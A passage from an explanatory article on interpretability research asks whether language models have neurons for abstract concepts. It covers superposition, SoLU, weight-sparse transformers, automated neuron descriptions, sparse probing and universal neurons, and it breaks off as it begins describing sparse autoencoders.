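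Suppose that the features are weddings, tax law, chess, volcanoes and knitting, in that order around the pentagon, and that one of the two axes points towards weddings. A feature's score on this axis is the cosine of its angle:

| Feature | Angle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weddings | 0° | 1 |
| Tax law | 72° | 0.31 |
| Chess | 144° | −0.81 |
| Volcanoes | 216° | −0.81 |
| Knitting | 288° | 0.31 |

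A "neuron" that measured this score and passed on only positive values would respond strongly to weddings and weakly to tax law and knitting. Its 20 strongest activations could all be about weddings, so a standard search would describe it as a wedding neuron. If the axis instead pointed halfway between weddings and tax law, the network would work equally well, but both topics would score 0.81 and the neuron would look polysemantic even in a list of its top texts.

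The network can still recover the features. If the squared length of each direction is 1.447 and each constant in *b* is −0.447, a wedding at full strength gives 1.447 − 0.447 = 1 for weddings and 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0 for tax law and knitting. The ReLU sets the negative results for chess and volcanoes to 0. The network recovers weaker activations less accurately, since a wedding at half strength gives 0.28 instead of 0.5.

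The errors are larger when two features are active at once. If a text is about weddings and chess, the calculation gives zero for both and 0.45 for tax law, which lies between them. But if each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then when one is active, the chance that at least one of the other four is too is 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%. If each is active 20% of the time, the chance is 59%.

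Real layers have far more than two dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, two randomly chosen directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the layer has space for far more than 4,096 features. But the small overlaps can add up. If 100 features were active at once in random directions, their combined interference with another feature would typically be about 0.16.

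### Why some features line up with neurons

The pentagon can have any orientation because nothing acts separately on the two numbers in *h*. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the network's behavior unchanged, so it makes little sense to ask what a single unit in *h* represents. An MLP layer, however, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues call the neurons of such a layer a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for such units.

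A small example shows why the nonlinearity favours alignment. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and two features, *a* and *b*, which are never negative. If each feature has its own neuron, the ReLU leaves both unchanged. If the neurons instead compute ReLU(*a* + *b*) and ReLU(*a* − *b*), the ReLU can lose information. Without it, the next layer could recover *a* as half the sum of the two neurons and *b* as half the difference. With it, an input where *a* is 0 and *b* is 1 produces activations of 1 and 0, so the next layer recovers 0.5 for both features. Adding constants inside the ReLUs could prevent this by keeping their inputs positive, but then the ReLUs would have no effect.

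Elhage and colleagues tested how strong this preference is by adding a ReLU to the compressed layer of their toy model. They used ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. For each setting, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

| How often each feature was active | What the five neurons represented |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Five features, with one neuron each |
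| 20% to 50% | Three features with their own neurons, and three more sharing two neurons |
| 15% | Two features with their own neurons, and five more sharing three neurons |
| 12% | One feature with its own neuron, and six more sharing four neurons |
| 5% to 8% | Eight features sharing all five neurons |
| 4% or less | Ten features, each represented by a different pair of neurons |

So a single layer can contain both neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several (polysemantic neurons), and rare features are the most likely to share neurons. One weakness of the test is that the network only had to copy its input, which doesn't require the nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute absolute values, which does require it, and found that features could share neurons there too.

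Rare features may remain spread across several neurons even when there are enough neurons to separate them. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that many arrangements work well when only one feature is active, and that alignment with neurons mainly helps when several are. If two independent features are each active 1% of the time, they occur together in one input in 10,000. Training then puts little pressure on the network to separate them, and training noise or a penalty on large weights could easily have a greater effect.

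### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Superposition leads to polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles in a layer of two neurons. If each feature's direction is 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features. Yet the layer has enough dimensions for both features, the features don't interfere, and rotating the space by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron.

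Some calculations also mix their inputs naturally. To multiply two numbers, a network can use the identity

*xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4

and approximate each square with a few neurons. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes, a researcher who tested these neurons by changing *x* and *y* separately would find that they respond to both and might call them polysemantic. A comment on the post adds that a neuron may respond to one concept that the researcher doesn't know. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might see a unit that tracks entropy respond to heating and to the mixing of gases, and conclude that it had two unrelated meanings.

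*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that neurons can also become polysemantic by accident, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Training starts from random weights, so each feature begins slightly correlated with some neurons, and training strengthens the best match. If two features share a best match, they may both end up on that neuron. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 4,096 chance of sharing a best match, so about eight collisions are expected. Some of these disappear during training because the features interfere. The effect probably depends on the features rarely occurring together, because otherwise sharing a neuron would cause more errors.

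Some apparent polysemanticity may come from words with several meanings. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and texts about money may be responding only to the word, not to two concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of polysemanticity have overlooked this difference. A neuron that responds only to the word would be neither abstract nor evidence of superposition.

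These explanations differ in what better searches should find. If features are only rotated relative to the neurons, or share neurons by accident, a layer could in principle be rearranged or retrained so that every concept had its own neuron. If a layer represents ten times as many features as it has neurons, most concepts can't have their own. Shi and colleagues report that researchers have not measured the relative size of these effects in trained models. The post on superposition says that superposition likely causes a substantial fraction of polysemanticity, and argues that the mildest alternatives do not explain neurons that respond strongly to completely unrelated things.

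Other researchers accept that features share dimensions but question how the toy model explains it. In the basic version, the features are independent and overlap only makes reconstruction worse. Real concepts often occur together, as weddings and churches do. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that overlap between such features can improve reconstruction, because each feature is evidence for the other. The effect is strongest when the layer is very narrow and training penalises large weights. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and argues that language models use the angles between important features to represent how the concepts are related, rather than keeping those features nearly at right angles. Its evidence comes from a fairly small set of features for which people had also provided ratings.

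If this is right, a neuron may often respond to a group of related concepts, rather than to unrelated ones like the weddings and tax law in the pentagon example. CLIP's Trump neuron, for instance, also fires for Mike Pence. Whether such a neuron counts as abstract would then depend on how broad a concept can be.

### Why CLIP's last layer might be different

Goh and colleagues found so many clear neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder that it is surprising if superposition is common. The possible explanations are conjectures. The nonlinearity is unlikely to be enough to explain the difference from language models, because image networks and transformer MLP layers both apply one to each neuron. It is also not obvious that the concepts are more common in CLIP's training data than in a language model's. Each search query could contribute at most 20,000 pairs, or 0.005%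 of CLIP's training set, although other queries would have found more pictures of the same subjects.

A more plausible difference is how important the concepts are to each model's task. CLIP has to find the right caption among 32,768, and recognising Spider-Man rules out almost all of them. Knowing that a page is about Spider-Man can also help a language model, but many of the tokens it has to predict are words like "the", which the topic hardly affects. By the logic of the toy model, Spider-Man would then be more likely to get its own neuron in CLIP than in a language model.

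The position of the layer may matter too. A layer near CLIP's output mainly has to represent what helps match a picture with a caption. A language model's MLP layers also have to handle word fragments, grammar, spelling and code, so there may be many more narrow features for the same number of neurons. Researchers could test these ideas by training similar networks on tasks where topics matter to different degrees and counting how many topics get their own neurons. The toy model would also explain why CLIP has neurons for only a few of the people it recognises, if the others matter less to its task.

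### SoLU: changing the activation function

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make language models whose features align with neurons. The team, at Anthropic, replaced the nonlinear function in the MLP layers. The usual function, GeLU, is approximately *x* · sigmoid(1.7*x*), where sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and it treats each neuron separately. The new function, SoLU, is

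SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*)

where softmax(*x*)ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ). The softmax values of a layer add up to 1, so a neuron with a large input leaves less for the others. For example, SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but it turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of its strength.

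With SoLU alone, the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each number and divides the results by the list's standard deviation. The new models, which ranged from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

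The team compared neurons from models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size, they picked 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model, 600 in total. Some of the researchers then judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages on which it fired strongly and had one to two minutes to look for a pattern. They marked the neuron as interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

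In the models with up to 40 layers, SoLU increased the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. That difference is five neurons out of 60 and could easily be due to chance, but the larger increase appeared at all four smaller sizes. The team also tested 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the baseline and SoLU models, so SoLU was probably not responsible for the whole improvement.

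Elhage and colleagues don't know why the effect was weaker in the largest model. They had the impression that its neurons represent more sophisticated concepts, which may take longer than two minutes to recognise. If so, the test missed some of the most abstract neurons. Alternatively, something about training deep models may weaken SoLU's effect. The 35% isn't comparable with the 76% for CLIP, because the two teams used different materials and standards.

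### The neurons that SoLU revealed

The team also explored the SoLU models less formally and found that neurons differed by depth. In early layers, many neurons combined tokens into words or distinguished the uses of a token. For example, three separate neurons fired on "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In late layers, many did the reverse and helped to spell words out. One fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely to come next, as in "stragglers".

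The more abstract neurons were in the middle layers. One fired on numbers only when they counted people, whether written as digits or words. The team also described the middle layers as dealing with ideas such as "any clause that describes music". They found neurons for famous people and geographical regions, and noted that many types of neuron matched those in CLIP. They suggested that because CLIP's image encoder had to match pictures with text, it may have learned features that occur naturally in language models.

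These neurons are the closest counterparts to CLIP's that early searches found in text-only models. The people-counting neuron responds to counts of people written in different ways and appears to ignore numbers that count other things. But the team examined most neurons only briefly and was not very confident in most of its descriptions. It said it had mostly been unable to find such neurons in ordinary models. Ordinary models might represent the same concepts with directions that combine many neurons, and SoLU might move some of those concepts onto single neurons.

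### The features that SoLU hid

The extra LayerNorm partly undoes what SoLU does. Because it rescales the whole list, multiplying every activation by the same number makes no difference to its output. The division in the softmax is a multiplication of this kind, so

LN(*x* · softmax(*x*)) = LN(*x* · exp(*x*))

and the rest of the model receives exactly what it would receive without the division. For example, SoLU reduces (1, 1, 0, 0) to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), but LayerNorm then turns this into (1, 1, −1, −1). A researcher who looks at the activations before LayerNorm, as the judges did, sees a faint pattern that the next layer receives at full strength.

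Elhage and colleagues suspected that the models were using the LayerNorm after SoLU to keep features that were not aligned with neurons. One of them sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Many more of the weak activations were unrelated to these words after LayerNorm than before it. The sorter knew which examples were which, so bias is possible, but the team thought the effect was too large to be an accident. SoLU apparently made some features easier to find and others harder.

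SoLU's effect on performance is also evidence for superposition. Performance dropped when SoLU discouraged shared neurons and recovered when LayerNorm made sharing possible again. Elhage and colleagues called this the first real evidence, though only circumstantial, for preferring superposition to other explanations. LayerNorm may also have helped for other reasons, such as making training more stable.

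The test covered only strong activations. The team had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at those strengths would usually have one meaning at all strengths, but later experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to have clear strong activations. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore good evidence that SoLU made the strongest activations easier to understand, but much weaker evidence that it produced neurons with a single meaning.

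### Setting most weights to zero

In a newer approach, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections between neurons by training transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In an ordinary model, a concept can use hundreds of neurons without requiring extra connections, because all the connections already exist. In a weight-sparse model, each additional neuron takes up some of a small, fixed number of connections, so training favors using as few neurons as possible.

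The OpenAI team trained the models only on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every table and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited how many units could be active, to about one in four.

They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, replacing the activity of everything else with its average. In the weight-sparse models, these parts had about one sixteenth as many connections as in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss.

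The quotation task used two MLP neurons. One fired for both kinds of opening quotation mark, and the other's activation was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. This circuit used nine of the 41 connections that linked its main parts to the rest of the model. The team also checked its units on the full training data, where only some had a single meaning.

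Both neurons are simple and useful, but no more abstract than the quotation cell that Karpathy and colleagues found in 2015. The 20 tasks concern Python code, so they could not have revealed neurons for sadness or Christmas. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several units that also did other things, although this happened less than in ordinary models. They suggested that this was because a little superposition may always be useful, or because their models were too narrow.

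Weight sparsity reduces capability much more than SoLU does. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as ordinary models of similar ability. At a given model size, removing more connections makes the model's parts easier to understand but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both, but the team had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models understandable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

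A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of neurons. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This is encouraging for the method, but a weight can have a clear role without connecting to an abstract neuron.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a weight-sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges", which translate each model's activity into the other's at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single mark. The translated change can affect many units at once, so the result is evidence that the ordinary model has a direction for the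 type of quotation mark, but not that it has a neuron for it.

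## Does checking every neuron turn up abstract ones?

Checking every neuron turns up some that respond to more than a single word. Since 2023, thorough searches of text-only models have found individual neurons that respond to French text, medical writing, particular sports, and places in Japan or Latin America. Such neurons seem to be a small minority, and researchers have tested few of them on enough unrelated text to show that each responds to only one concept.

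### A description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL, the model that Nanda suggested searching for neurons like CLIP's, has 307,200 MLP neurons. Nobody could read the top texts for all of them, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4, a much larger OpenAI model. Their procedure had three steps for each neuron:

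1. GPT-4 reads texts that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the neuron, and 0 means that they are no help. Half of the texts for scoring were ones that strongly activate the neuron, and the other half were random. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes on the project, also describe a stricter score:

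1 − *D*(predicted) / *D*(average)

*D*(predicted) is how much GPT-2 XL's output changes when the predicted activations replace the real ones, and *D*(average) is how much it changes when the neuron's average activation replaces them. Comparing the two accounts for what the neuron does in the model, but it took too much compute to do for every neuron, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

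Most scores were low. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average as 0.151, and in most layers, scores close to zero were the most common. OpenAI's announcement, also called *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 and describes most of them as "not very interesting".

A neuron with a low score may have a clear meaning. The neuron may respond to several things, or to one thing that has no short name in English, or GPT-4 may have missed the pattern. OpenAI found that people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting neurons.

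The team also looked for directions that were easier to describe than neurons. They started from random directions in layer 10 and alternated between describing a direction and adjusting it to fit its description better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of the layer's neurons, which averaged 0.147. But the procedure selected directions for being easy to describe, and GPT-2 XL may not use them.

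Scores also fell in deeper layers and in larger models. Nanda had warned that conceptual features might occur only in models much larger than GPT-2 XL. If so, this method would work less well in the models that have more of these features.

To find neurons that respond to more than particular tokens, the team compared GPT-4's descriptions with a lookup table of each neuron's average activation on each token. If the table predicts a neuron's activations well, the neuron probably responds to single tokens. This comparison led them to neurons for similes. They also found a neuron for breaks in a pattern and one for "don't stop". A simile can be about anything, so a simile neuron is more abstract than a neuron for the word "like". But most English similes contain "like" or "as", which makes them much easier to detect than sadness.

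### Testing the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked the most successful descriptions. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, had scores of at least 0.8, and the team sampled 300 of them. For each one, another language model wrote sentences containing words or phrases that fitted the description. The team also collected text on which the neuron fired and had the language model judge whether that text fitted the description. They counted any positive activation as firing, so weak activations mattered as much as strong ones.

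On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words and phrases that matched their descriptions, and only 50% of the text they fired on matched. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" in one sentence but fired in another about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if "2001" occurs in one of the five random texts used for scoring. If one text in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%. The research group EleutherAI gives a similar example of a unit that responds to "stop" in some contexts but not others. Predicting a high activation on every "stop" would still give a high correlation. Overly broad descriptions can therefore score well,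 and they make a neuron look more abstract than it is.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses neurons for the concepts in GPT-4's descriptions of them. They gave it prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with its value from the same prompt with the year 2000. If the neuron carried the year, the model should have answered 2001. They found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect, but this is a demanding test because the other neurons still carry the original year. Groups of neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions mostly did no better than random groups. Groups chosen because their activations followed the concept did much better, and in the first layer the best 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect.

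The evidence from GPT-2 XL is weak by the four criteria for an abstract neuron. A few neurons respond to a pattern across different wordings, but even the best descriptions were often wrong about what else made a neuron fire, especially at low activations. No single neuron's activation determined an answer. The project carried out Nanda's proposal literally, by examining every neuron in the model. It did not establish that GPT-2 XL has a neuron for Christmas or sadness, but it can't rule one out, because GPT-4 based its descriptions mainly on each neuron's strongest activations and got many of them wrong.

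### Starting from a concept

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with a concept and looking for the neurons that best distinguished text with it from text without it. Their method, sparse probing, trains the same kind of classifier that revealed the sentiment neuron, but lets it use at most *k* neurons from a layer. The team first kept the neurons whose average activations differed most between the two kinds of text. They then trained the classifier repeatedly, each time dropping the neurons with the smallest weights, until *k* had fallen from 256 to 1. With *k* at 1, the classifier is one neuron and a cut-off, so its accuracy shows how well a single neuron can detect the concept.

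They measured accuracy by the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if the precision, *P*, and the recall, *R*, are both high. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences that the classifier finds.

The team tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, which are text-only models from EleutherAI with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people, such as their occupation.

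| What the team looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| The language of a text, the programming language or the type of document | Single neurons that fire almost only in one context, mostly in the middle layers |
| Compound words such as "social security" | Groups of polysemantic neurons in the early layers |
| Types of athlete | Single neurons that respond to a sport in general |
| Whether a person is alive, and their gender | Single neurons |

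One neuron in the middle layers fires on French text, one on US patent documents and one on code in the programming language Go. The Go neuron responds to the word "return" only in Go, although the word occurs in many programming languages. The team recorded these neurons' activations on every token and set each neuron to zero to see whether the model used it. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing one neuron made predictions of French text 8% worse and hardly affected predictions of other text. In the largest, with about 524,000 neurons, removing one made predictions of French text only 0.2% worse.

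These neurons meet the four criteria better than those in GPT-2 XL. But French is a property of the words themselves, so a French neuron can respond to any topic without representing what the text means. The sports neurons are closer to CLIP's. The team found them by looking for types of athlete, but each neuron also fires on other words connected with its sport. The apparent hockey neuron turned out to respond to Canada, so the team would have mislabeled it if they had tested it only on athletes' names.

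The compound words are a clear case of superposition. Many neurons in the early layers distinguished a compound such as "prime factors" almost perfectly from other phrases containing "prime" or "factors", but they also responded to many unrelated phrases in a wider range of text. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. A neuron's top texts can be misleading. In a search of 10 billion tokens, one of the polysemantic neurons fired on part of German words beginning with "Schönhe" in 16 of its top 20 texts, which gives no hint of the other phrases it responds to.

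Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but not for every feature. Only models above a certain size had dedicated neurons for facts about people and for some contexts. The number of neurons used for parts of speech and compound words changed little with model size, and for some very simple features, such as capitalization, the smallest models used the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models learn rarer features and also split broad features into narrower ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet.

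This partly supports Nanda's warning that GPT-2 XL might be too small. It also means that a larger model might have several narrower neurons for Christmas instead of a single general one. The team did not settle this, because most of its features concerned grammar, formatting, types of text and facts about people, not topics like Christmas or emotions like sadness.

### Why rare concepts are hard to test

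A neuron can be an excellent classifier in a probing test and still fire mostly on other things. Suppose that a concept is present on one token in 1,000, and that a neuron fires on 90% of those tokens and on 1% of all the others. The share of its firings that mark the concept is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

where *p* is how common the concept is, *r* is how often the neuron fires when it is present, and *q* is how often the neuron fires when it is absent. With these numbers, the share is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%. In contrast, a test set for probing often contains equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept:

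| | Balanced test of 2,000 tokens | A million tokens of ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with the concept | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Firings on the concept | 900 | 900 |
| Firings on anything else | 10 | 9,990 |
| Share of firings on the concept | 99% | 8% |
| F1 score | 0.94 | 0.15 |

Both columns describe the same neuron. For even half of its firings in ordinary text to mark the concept, it would have to fire on no more than about one in 1,100 of the other tokens. A test with 1,000 of those other tokens can hardly measure a rate that low.

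Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia with an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations on ordinary text. The rest were on section titles, so the neuron probably represents a broader concept than the one they tested. Other neurons with high scores may respond to unrelated things, and the score doesn't distinguish them from neurons that represent a broader concept.

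The 8% is a share of firings, regardless of their strength. If the neuron in the example fired ten times as strongly on the concept as on anything else, the concept would account for 47% of its total activation, and a higher cut-off might exclude most of the other firings. To judge a neuron, researchers need to know both how often and how strongly it fires on ordinary text.

Some recent searches avoid choosing a cut-off. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks sentences by a neuron's activation and calculates the average precision. For each sentence about the concept, this measure finds what share of the sentences ranked that high or higher are about the concept, then averages the shares. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) uses the same measure to find neurons that respond to a concept, such as a dwelling, in several languages. The score still depends on which sentences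 are ranked. For example, a neuron that separates sentences about one psychological concept from sentences about others might also fire on recipes.

### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Another way to search is to look for neurons that reappear each time a model is trained, which requires neither a list of concepts nor a description of each neuron. A concept important enough to get its own neuron might get one in every training run. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such neurons in five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran the copies on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they then found the neuron in each of the other copies that had the most strongly correlated activations.

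Some correlation would occur even if individual neurons had no special meaning, so the team repeated the comparison after mixing the neurons of each layer in the other copies into random directions. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation was at least 0.5 higher with real neurons than with the random mixtures. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this standard. The share was similar in a small Pythia model and about 4% in the small GPT-2.

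The inputs to the universal neurons' nonlinear function were usually negative and occasionally very high, as expected if each neuron responds to one fairly rare thing. Most of those the team could classify were not abstract. The most common type responds to a single word or part of a word. Others respond to a letter of the alphabet, the previous token, the position in the text or a grammatical property such as negation.

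The team also found many neurons for topics and contexts. One fires in medical text, and three others fire most strongly on places in Canada, Japan and Latin America. These resemble CLIP's region neurons, and they recur across models, so they are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. But the team labeled neurons automatically, using vocabulary lists, grammar software, document sources and a rough topic model. Gurnee and colleagues say this left many interpretable neurons uncategorized, so nobody knows how many of the 1,253 are abstract.

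The 1.3% figure also doesn't put an upper limit on abstract neurons in general. It is better evidence that a feature with its own neuron in one model rarely has its own neuron in another trained separately. Depending on the starting weights, a concept might have its own neuron in one copy of a model and share several neurons with other concepts in another copy.

Many of the universal neurons in the later layers are easier to understand from their output. One makes all years between 1700 and 2050 more likely as the next token, and others make years less likely. The neurons that suppress years fire far more often when the next token is a year, perhaps to correct an overconfident prediction. Someone who read only the text before these tokens could easily miss that the neurons are related to years.

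Researchers can sometimes find context neurons without searching large amounts of text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses the weights of GPT-2 Small and a single sample text to find first-layer neurons that depend on the surrounding passage. The method can find neurons that didn't fire on the sample text, so it is useful for finding ones that rarely fire. One of the neurons it found distinguishes American English from Commonwealth English. This neuron responds to a property of the whole passage, but like the French neuron, it concerns the form of the text more than its meaning.

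### Describing every neuron in Llama

Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, repeated the exhaustive search on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a newer model with 458,752 MLP neurons. They generated 25 possible descriptions for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations on other text. They did this separately for positive and negative activations. Instead of GPT-4, they used smaller models they had trained to write and score descriptions, which reduced the total cost to about $21,000.

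The scores were much higher than for GPT-2 XL, and in each layer the most common scores were close to or above 0.5. On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61, while descriptions by one of the researchers, who spent about three and a half minutes on each neuron, averaged 0.55. When the team scored the same descriptions with a general-purpose model that had no special training for the task, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, respectively. So part of the improvement over GPT-2 XL comes from the scoring model. The subject model and the texts were also different, so we can't conclude from the scores that Llama's neurons are clearer.

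The scores are also weak evidence of whether a neuron is abstract. One neuron's description scored 0.83 and covers technical terms from reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by reward. It includes phrases such as "off-policy" and "confidence rate", so the neuron appears to respond to a topic. Another scored 0.86 but lists fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", which share only letters.

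Choi and colleagues scored the descriptions on 20 strongly activating texts and five random ones, so the descriptions share some of the weaknesses that Huang and colleagues found in those of GPT-2 XL's neurons. When Transluce used the descriptions to investigate Llama's mistakes, some neurons with "bible" in their descriptions fired on text unrelated to the Bible, and the team suggested that superposition might be the reason. They also noticed that some of the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on activations below the range they had described.

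In neurons that multiply two quantities, the sign of the activation doesn't show which of the four combinations of signs produced it. Gerstner and Schütze have published records for every neuron in OLMo-7B that give the frequency of each combination and its strongest examples from about 20 million tokens. Researchers can use these records to look for concepts that an ordinary list of top texts would miss, but somebody still has to interpret the examples.

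### Searches for specific concepts since 2025

Searches of newer models have produced better evidence that a model uses a single neuron for a concept. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) discusses neurons that Hong and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B in 2025. Each neuron's output vector strongly promotes words related to a specific concept, and removing these neurons makes the model worse at producing knowledge about that concept. This at least partly meets the criterion that GPT-2 XL's neurons failed. But the search selected neurons by their output, so it doesn't show whether they fire on every description of the concept and only on those.

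It is also hard to tell whether a neuron responds to a concept or just to the word for it. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, addresses this for OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained mainly on code. To study the "for" loop in Python, for example, the method generates programs that contain one, and other programs in which "for" appears in a comment, a piece of quoted text or another grammatical role. Each neuron's score is

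(average activation in loops − average activation elsewhere) / *σ*

where *σ* is how much the neuron's activation normally varies at that kind of position in ordinary code. A neuron that responds only to the word "for" gets a score near zero. Wilam also generates the programs twice, to measure how much the scores change by chance. The method covers 188 elements of Python and treats the 5% of neurons with the highest scores as carrying each one, so it does not look for a single neuron per concept. A similar comparison could test a possible Christmas neuron on Christmas scenes that never use the word, and on people whose surname is Christmas.

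The most favourable results for single neurons come from mixture-of-experts models, which many developers now use for their largest systems. Each MLP layer in these models consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) applied sparse probing to 12 models and 58 concepts, training classifiers on every layer and every expert and reporting the best result for each concept. Single neurons in mixture-of-experts models often reached nearly perfect F1 scores, while those in ordinary models scored much lower.

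The difference remained when Herbst and colleagues compared a mixture-of-experts model from the OLMo family with OLMo-7B, an ordinary model that uses about seven times as many parameters for each token. Models that sent each token to a smaller share of their experts also had clearer neurons. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sending tokens to a smaller share of experts reduces superposition.

Part of the advantage may come from how they ran the test. They trained and tested each expert's classifiers only on tokens that the router had sent to that expert. If the router sends half of a concept's tokens elsewhere, those tokens don't count as misses, so a neuron can score nearly 1 while detecting only half of the concept's tokens. A mixture-of-experts model also has many more candidates for the best result. They balanced the test sets before this filtering, so the problem of rare concepts remains,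 although a neuron can't fire on a token that its expert never receives. The 58 concepts covered parts of speech, LaTeX (a system for typesetting scientific papers), code and natural-language text, so the results are stronger evidence of neurons with a single, fairly simple meaning than of neurons like CLIP's.

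## Do learned dictionaries find concepts that neurons miss?

Learned dictionaries find many concepts that no single neuron represents. A dictionary is a large set of directions, called features, that a second network learns from a model's activity without researchers choosing the concepts in advance. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic found features for Arabic script, sadness and errors in computer code. Most of the features it compared with neurons had no close match. But even the largest of these dictionaries, with 34 million features, lacked features for many rare concepts that the model had learned. Later work found that many of the most frequently active features are near copies of single neurons.

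### How a sparse autoencoder works

The standard learned dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers train it after the language model is finished, without changing the model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-step version whose input is the vector *x*, a layer's activations at one token.

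1. The encoder calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each entry in the dictionary.
2. A ReLU sets the negative results to zero, which leaves only a few entries active.
3. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active entry by the entry's activation and adds up the results.

In symbols, the first two steps and the third are

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

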